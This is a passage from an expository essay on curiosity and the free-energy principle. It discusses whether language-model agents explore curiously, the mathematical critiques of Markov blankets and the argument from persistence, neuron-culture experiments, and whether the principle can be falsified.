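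The same disagreement can also make an agent more cautious. In a table of earlier work, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) lists disagreement as an exploration bonus in *Plan2Explore* but as a penalty in systems that learn from a fixed set of data. Such a system can't test its predictions by acting on them, so it makes sense for it to avoid situations where its models disagree. Measuring a world model's uncertainty therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should seek or avoid it. The designer decides that, just as the choice between G and the free energy of the future determines whether expected changes in belief count for or against a plan.

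Nobody has shown that active inference explores better than these methods. Heins and colleagues compared AXIOM with the standard DreamerV3, not with a version that seeks disagreement, and the robot study didn't make that comparison either. Testing this would require giving the same world model each kind of curiosity in turn, as some of the experiments on noise-robust rewards did.

### Language models

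Large language models learn a great deal from data they didn't choose. During their initial training, they predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote and engineers selected. This training fits the model to an enormous amount of text by lowering the text's average surprisal.

This is strong evidence that a learner can acquire a rich world model without being curious. It doesn't show that curiosity is unnecessary altogether, since much of the text the model learns from exists because people investigated something.

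Language models can also work as agents that search the web, run programs or carry out experiments, and then they do affect what data they receive. Alfonso Amayuelas, Jürgen Schmidhuber and others argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026) that current agents of this kind explore "stochastically" and not curiously. In their view, a curious agent has to

- predict how its environment will respond to its actions,
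- improve those predictions during the task by using what it observes,
- choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions, and
- keep the improvements after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently take into account.

For fully open-ended curiosity, they add that the agent must choose for itself what to investigate.

They illustrate the difference with an agent studying a new material. A stochastic explorer generates many varied hypotheses and tests them in an arbitrary order. A curious explorer works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that best distinguishes between the hypotheses, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. This is close to what Friston's agent does in the coloured-ball task, although the argument doesn't depend on the free-energy principle.

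Amayuelas and colleagues find that many systems described as curious lack one of these elements. Some reward a model for producing text to which it assigns low probability, which encourages varied answers but doesn't measure what the model has learned about its environment. Voyager, an agent that stores pieces of program code that worked, doesn't choose actions to test its predictions. AlphaEvolve and the AI Scientist search for new algorithms and research results, but people still define the problems.

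A few systems come closer to learning world models this way. WorldLLM keeps a list of hypotheses in ordinary language and revises them as it gathers observations. It worked best with a reward for prediction error. A reward for learning progress worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. AutoDiscovery records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, and favours lines of inquiry that change the model's beliefs. Both systems choose data for what they might learn from it, and can do this without expected free energy (G).

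Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning, which already improves a language model's predictions during a task, may satisfy their first two conditions. But they argue that the agent doesn't choose its actions in order to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvements when the observations leave its context. The rewards that Elmoznino and colleagues calculate from in-context learning are a step towards getting agents to choose actions for this purpose.

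Requiring a curious agent to retain what it learns seems too strict. A person with severe amnesia may ask eager questions and forget the answers within minutes, but most people would still call her curious. Retention determines how much an agent benefits from its curiosity, not whether it is curious.

The condition about choosing actions is more important, but also harder to test from outside. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent two actions of similar value to its task and checking whether it prefers the more informative one. But information is often useful for the task. A coding agent may run a failing test before editing a program only because doing so helps it fix the bug. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore also require the preference to disappear when they switch off the agent's internal reward for learning, which they can do only if they know where that reward is.

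Their verdicts so far are based on the published designs of these systems rather than on such tests. The verdicts are about how agents choose their actions, not how good those choices are. A language-model agent might pick excellent experiments because it was trained on descriptions of thousands of others, even if it never estimates how much it will learn.

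## Is the whole brain a free-energy minimiser?

Someone can accept that the brain uses prediction errors to see without accepting that it does nothing else. In *The Problems with Prediction*, Sims separates four claims of increasing scope. Minimising surprise could explain some of perception, some of perception and movement, everything the brain does, or all biological processes. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, whom Sims quotes, defends the claim about the whole brain, which "leaves no other job for the brain to do than minimise free energy". Friston defends the claim about all biological processes. Godfrey-Smith allows that the theory may be right about perception in complex animals, but thinks it goes wrong when it is extended to action.

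Experiments on vision can support only the narrower claims. Supporters of the wider claims rely heavily on an argument from physics that starts from the fact that living things persist.

### The argument from persistence

The argument begins by dividing the world into a system, its surroundings and the boundary between them. The boundary is a Markov blanket if, once we know its state, the inside and the outside tell us nothing more about each other:

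p(inside, outside | boundary) = p(inside | boundary) × p(outside | boundary)

Suppose the weather around an animal is cold half the time. Sensors in its skin register the weather correctly 90% of the time, and a brain cell copies the sensors correctly 90% of the time. The cell therefore matches the weather 82% of the time, so the inside and the outside are related. But the sensors screen the cell from the weather, because once we know that they read "cold", the chance of cold weather is 90% whatever the cell is doing.

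In Friston's version, the boundary consists of sensory states, which the inside doesn't directly influence, and active states, which the outside doesn't directly influence. For vision, these could be retinal activity and eye movements. For a bacterium, they could be the cell surface and the protein filaments beneath it.

Next, the argument assumes that the system and its surroundings have a steady state, the stable set of long-run probabilities introduced earlier. In the simplest case, where the random fluctuations have constant strength, the predictable part of the motion is then

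f(x) = −Γ ∇S(x) + Q ∇S(x)

S(x) is the surprisal of state x under the steady-state probabilities, ∇S(x) is its slope, and Γ is the strength of the fluctuations. The term with Γ moves the system towards more probable states. The term with Q, called solenoidal flow, moves it between equally probable states. A marble circling inside a bowl as it rolls towards the bottom combines both kinds of motion.

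For example, suppose an animal's temperature varies around 37°C with a variance of 0.25. At 38°C, the slope of its surprisal is 4 nats per degree. If Γ is 0.05 square degrees per hour, the animal cools by 0.2 degrees an hour on average. A physiologist would describe this change as a return to normal temperature, and the free-energy principle describes it as a fall in surprisal.

The last step concerns beliefs. When the sensors read "cold", the brain cell is in its "cold" state 90% of the time, and the probability of cold weather is 90%. When they read "warm", both figures are 10%. Anyone who knew this correspondence could work out the probability of cold weather from the cell's average state. In this sense, the average state encodes a belief about the weather. The two percentages needn't be equal, as long as each average internal state corresponds to one set of probabilities.

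With some further assumptions, the average motion of the internal and active states reduces surprisal. If the encoded beliefs are exact, this is the same as reducing free energy. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, put the conclusion informally as "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". The physics review *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) presents this as a result about the most likely internal and external states. This restriction matters because a real animal is seldom in exactly its most likely state.

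### One principle for perception, learning and action

The other attraction of the whole-brain claim is that one theory covers perception, learning and movement. These usually have separate theories, but on this account all three lower free energy.

Supporters have also proposed circuits that could do this. In the usual scheme, cells in the upper layers of the cortex send prediction errors on to higher areas, and cells in deeper layers send predictions back. Learning adjusts the connections between cells, and attention amplifies the errors that the brain treats as reliable. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm and gives little weight to the evidence that the arm is still down. Reflexes then remove the error by moving the arm.

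The free-energy principle is less economical than it seems, because free energy is defined only relative to a world model. The model needed to recognise a face is very different from the one needed to walk, and most of the explanation is in those models. Some skilled actions may use no world model at all. Sims describes a "mixed" version of predictive processing, in which the brain combines prediction with simpler strategies. Evidence for error signals in the visual cortex would fit this version just as well as Hohwy's.

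### Neurons in a dish

Two experiments on cultured neurons come closer to testing the principle on living tissue. In 2022 Brett Kagan and others reported connecting human and mouse cortical neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The neurons grew on a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the neurons to signal the ball's position, and activity recorded in other areas moved the paddle. The neurons received a brief, predictable burst of stimulation when the paddle hit the ball and several seconds of unpredictable stimulation when it missed.

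The researchers reasoned that neurons that minimise free energy should change their activity to avoid unpredictable input, and so should learn to hit the ball. Rallies became longer after the first five minutes, while cultures that received no such feedback didn't improve in the same way. The improvement was small, and the cultures remained poor players.

But besides being more predictable, the feedback for a hit was much shorter than the feedback for a miss and came at a different voltage and frequency. Long, irregular stimulation might simply disrupt whichever connections had just produced a miss. A better control would follow each miss with stimulation that was equally long and strong but perfectly regular.

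Takuya Isomura and others published the second experiment in 2023. They stimulated cultures of rat cortical neurons through 32 electrodes, using two hidden signals that switched on and off at random. Half the electrodes followed one signal 75% of the time and the other signal 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. To respond to one signal alone, a neuron had to separate it from the mixture. Over 100 sessions, many neurons came to prefer one signal or the other.

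The researchers then treated each culture as a simple neural network and worked out the world model for which its activity would minimise free energy. Using data from early in training, they predicted how the connections would change later, and the predictions matched the changes they estimated from the recordings. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable disrupted the learning, as the theory predicts if excitability encodes prior beliefs about the signals.

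Predicting the cultures' later learning from earlier data is a real test, because the predictions could have been wrong. It is less clear what their success shows, because Isomura and others had already proved that a broad class of neural networks minimises free energy under some world model. If cultured neurons behave like a network of that class, the free-energy description will fit them automatically, so the experiment mainly supports the network model.

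Neither experiment bears much on curiosity. Isomura's cultures couldn't affect their input; Kagan's could, but the hypothesis was that they would avoid unpredictable input, the tendency that led to the dark-room problem.

### Errors and narrow conditions

Mathematicians have criticised the argument from persistence. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) checked each step of Friston's 2013 version and found that several fail.

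One problem was that papers on the principle treated two definitions of a Markov blanket as the same. Under one, the inside and the outside don't influence each other directly, while under the other they are statistically independent given the boundary. Biehl and colleagues showed that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four quantities, representing the outside, the senses, actions and the inside. The inside and the outside don't influence each other directly, but a correlation of about 0.15 remains between them even when we know the values of the senses and actions. This is because influences travel round the loop of sensing and acting, and the present state of the boundary doesn't capture all their effects.

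They also disproved the central lemma, according to which the internal states always encode beliefs for which the system's motion reduces free energy. Even where such beliefs exist, they can be arbitrarily far from the correct posterior. A system might then satisfy the equations without having inferred anything about its surroundings.

Friston and colleagues replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They limited the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions, and acknowledged that early papers hadn't made this explicit. They also argued that the distance between the encoded beliefs and the correct ones doesn't matter if it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change its slope. But they conceded that nothing guarantees this. They wrote that the principle is only the claim that we can always read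 such systems as approximately minimising variational free energy, not that the systems do minimise it.

In this newer version, the average internal state for each boundary state encodes beliefs, rather than the state the system is actually in. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory, which their counterexamples don't address. Their other worry is that the average internal state depends only on the boundary, so it can't contain any information about the outside that the boundary lacks. One could just as well say that the boundary holds the beliefs. In the weather example, the sensors match the weather 90% of the time and the brain cell only 82%.

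Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) asked how many systems meet the conditions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* The last three had also built active-inference models, so the criticism came from within the field. All four studied the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and have weak connections between their parts. They found exact Markov blankets only for special arrangements or combinations of values. The derivation also required removing the solenoidal flow between the parts, which meant making the system and its surroundings influence each other symmetrically. But living things depend on asymmetric exchanges of matter and energy with their environment.

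Their more basic objection is that the derivation confuses the average of a rate of change with the rate of change of an average. Suppose an external quantity y and a boundary quantity b change at the rates

dy/dt = −y + 2b

db/dt = −y − b

with equal random noise added to each. Without the noise, both would spiral in to zero. With it, the average value of y for any given b is 0.2b. When b is 1, the average y is therefore 0.2, and the average rate of change of y is −0.2 + 2, or +1.8, which points away from zero. But b is falling at an average rate of 1.2. Since the average y is always a fifth of b, it is falling too, at a rate of 0.24. The quantity that the theory links to free energy is the +1.8, which here has the wrong sign as a description of where the average is going.

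Supporters published several replies. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, agreed that a lack of direct connections between parts of a system doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. They worked out the extra conditions needed in systems with Gaussian steady states, and suggested that large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours may often meet these conditions. They left testing this in realistic models to future work. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that earlier papers had been ambiguous about average motion, but argued that the critics had misinterpreted how surprisal relates to free energy.

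Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, found the critics' derivations "largely correct" on two points and conjectured that a version of the principle about whole paths, rather than momentary states, would avoid the difficulty. Da Costa has since adopted such a version, in which the boundary has to screen the history of the inside from the history of the outside. This repair makes sense because the trace that travels round the loop in the counterexample comes from that history.

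The principle is easier to defend after this exchange, but narrower. It started as a claim about everything that persists and now applies only to systems that meet a list of conditions, and none of these replies shows that a brain meets them.

### Whose boundary is it?

Even a correct theorem about Markov blankets might not apply to the boundaries of living things. Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for a tool of statistical reasoning. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables that, once known, lets a statistician ignore the rest when predicting it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and others argue that the free-energy literature moves from treating blankets as parts of a model to treating them as real boundaries in the world.

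The difference matters because a statistical blanket depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes only the weather, the sensors and the brain cell, the animal's blanket is at its skin. But if the animal also has an internal clock that follows the seasons and makes the cell's "cold" state more likely in winter, the cell's activity provides information about the weather that the sensors don't. The sensors then no longer screen off the cell from the weather, even though the animal's skin hasn't moved.

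Vicente Raja and others have called this procedure the "Markov blanket trick". Theorists who can draw the boundary afterwards, wherever it works, can describe almost any process as inference.

One way to avoid the trick is to choose the boundary in advance and test it. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, did this for simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete for a nutrient and die. He took the flow of chemicals across each spot's edge as the blanket, and compared the concentration of one chemical in the core with its concentration in a ring just outside. If the flow was a blanket, the two concentrations should have been independent once the flow was known.

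Across about 96,000 observations, the correlation between core and ring was −0.24, and allowing for the flow weakened it only to −0.19. Results from 2,500 further simulations were similar. A measure that also detects nonlinear relationships rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

Pearson's explanation is that the flow depends on the difference between the two sides. Two tossed coins are independent, but if someone tells us that they match, seeing one reveals the other. Similarly, once we know the flow across the edge, we can infer more about the concentration on one side from the concentration on the other. Using the concentrations at the edge as the blanket instead reduced the measure only slightly, to 0.061 nats. A band of surroundings about as thick as the spot's radius did screen the spot from everything beyond the band. But this would happen in any medium with short-range interactions, and Pearson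 doesn't take it as a sign of inference.

The test is limited because Pearson summarised each side by a single average, and some other division of the full system might still work. The spots also aren't brains, but they are the sort of compact, self-maintaining objects for which the principle was supposed to hold easily.

Supporters have a reply to the general problem. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes much of the criticism to earlier papers' focus on fixed blankets, and proposes blankets that can move and change with the object. This suits living things, which constantly replace their material. It would help to answer where an object ends, but it leaves open whether the inside of the object has beliefs.

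### Inference that only looks like inference

Physicists can calculate a thrown ball's path by finding the least action, but the ball doesn't calculate anything. If the brain minimises free energy only in this sense, the principle describes the brain's behaviour without explaining how the brain produces it.

On similar grounds, the philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright have questioned whether the principle can serve as a first principle for the life sciences. Biologists usually explain something by identifying the parts involved and showing how they produce it. A theorem that applies equally to a cell and a brain can't do that, because the two have different parts.

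Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science, draws a more favourable conclusion in *The Math is Not the Territory* (2021). Andrews treats the free-energy principle as a formal structure for building models. In Andrews's view, it is not itself a claim about the brain, so it is a mistake to praise it as a discovery or criticise it as biologically unrealistic. Only the models researchers build with it can be realistic or unrealistic.

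Friston and colleagues more or less accept this division of labour. They call the derivation itself "just a theoretical exercise" and say that things get more interesting when someone writes down a specific world model and uses it to simulate behaviour. That is a fair answer to Colombo and Wright, as long as nobody then uses the theorem as evidence that the brain contains such a model, since a marble in a bowl satisfies the same kind of equation.

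The whole-brain claim also requires predictions to serve as desires. Sims quotes Giovanni Pezzulo and others, who write that in their scheme "the concept of rewards is replaced by the realization of prior preferences". Sims worries that this removes the distinction between what is likely and what is valuable, which we need to explain why anyone pursues an unlikely goal. The newer models from the dark-room debate preserve the distinction, but the brain then has at least two tasks, predicting what will happen and pursuing what it prefers, even if a single formula combines them.

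Godfrey-Smith thinks the theory has the relationship between acting and predicting backwards. In his view, animals act to get things done, and they predict because predicting helps them act. His example of the spawning corals supports this view well.

### Can the principle be wrong?

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), which tries to connect the free-energy principle with a theory of consciousness, identifies the principle's generality as the main complaint against it. Some researchers think its predictions differ too little from those of other theories to be falsifiable. Friston answers that the principle is mathematics, so it isn't meant to be falsifiable. In a 2018 interview, he called the demand for falsifiability "a category error". Seth and colleagues likewise describe the principle as a framework rather than a testable hypothesis.

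Sun and Firestone find this "a little too clever". They grant that a framework can't be false, but supporters also say that this one explains everything about the mind, and that claim can be false. Reinforcement isn't a falsifiable hypothesis either, but the behaviourists' thesis that it explains all human behaviour turned out to be false. Sun and Firestone would therefore ask which mental phenomena the framework helps to explain, and they doubt that art, adventure and charity are among them.

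They also ask why anyone should adopt it. There are many unfalsifiable ways to redescribe the mind, and Skinner at least had a reason for choosing his, since he thought talk of inner mental states was unscientific. One answer is that the mathematics of free energy gives modellers a practical way to approximate Bayesian inference. That is a good reason to use the mathematics, but statisticians who have no view about brains use it for the same reason.

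Much of this dispute goes away if we ask what would count against each claim separately.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Systems that meet certain conditions look as if they minimise free energy | A counterexample or a mistake in the proof |
| A particular system meets those conditions | Measurements in which the boundary fails to screen the inside |
| The cortex passes predictions down and errors up | Recordings that don't show these signals where the theory puts them |
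| An animal chooses actions by expected free energy | Choices that a rival formula predicts better |
| Minimising free energy explains everything the brain does | Important behaviour that the theory doesn't help to explain |

The defence that the principle can't be false applies at most to the first row, and even there critics have found mistakes in particular proofs. Every other row is an ordinary claim that needs its own evidence. The whole-brain claim, in the last row, has the least support of the five. The neuron-culture experiments test particular models of small networks, and the argument from persistence would hold even if the brain worked in a completely different way.

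Some supporters have become more cautious too. Maxwell Ramstead has written many papers defending the principle. In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), he calls it potentially extremely useful but says that in some respects it "has yet to live up to the hype". He notes that people have presented it as an empirical principle, a mathematical theory of every "thing", a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and that it is hard to see how it could be all of these at once.

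### Stones don't explore

Suppose the temperature of a stone in a cellar varies around 10°C with a variance of 0.25, and Γ is again 0.05. At 11°C the stone cools by an average of 0.2 degrees an hour. The calculation is the same as for the animal with a temperature of 38°C, and surprisal falls in both cases. If the principle covers anything that persists, it covers the stone, which shows no curiosity.

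A supporter could exclude the stone because it hardly acts on its surroundings, but that wouldn't exclude a refrigerator with a thermostat, which does act on them and keeps its temperature within narrow limits for years without exploring. Adding expected free energy doesn't separate curious systems from incurious ones either, as the limpet example shows.

To explain why a rat explores a maze, we need a model that specifies what the rat is uncertain about, how far ahead it plans, what it prefers and how it weighs gaining information against those preferences. Researchers can build such a model by simply assuming that the rat minimises expected free energy. Biehl and colleagues point out that their criticisms don't affect models of this kind, because the models don't depend on the argument from persistence.

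Neither the errors in the physics nor a flawless proof about persisting systems would affect whether a model of the rat is correct. If the model predicts that the rat will inspect a new object and the rat reliably ignores it, the model is wrong, even though the rat persists.
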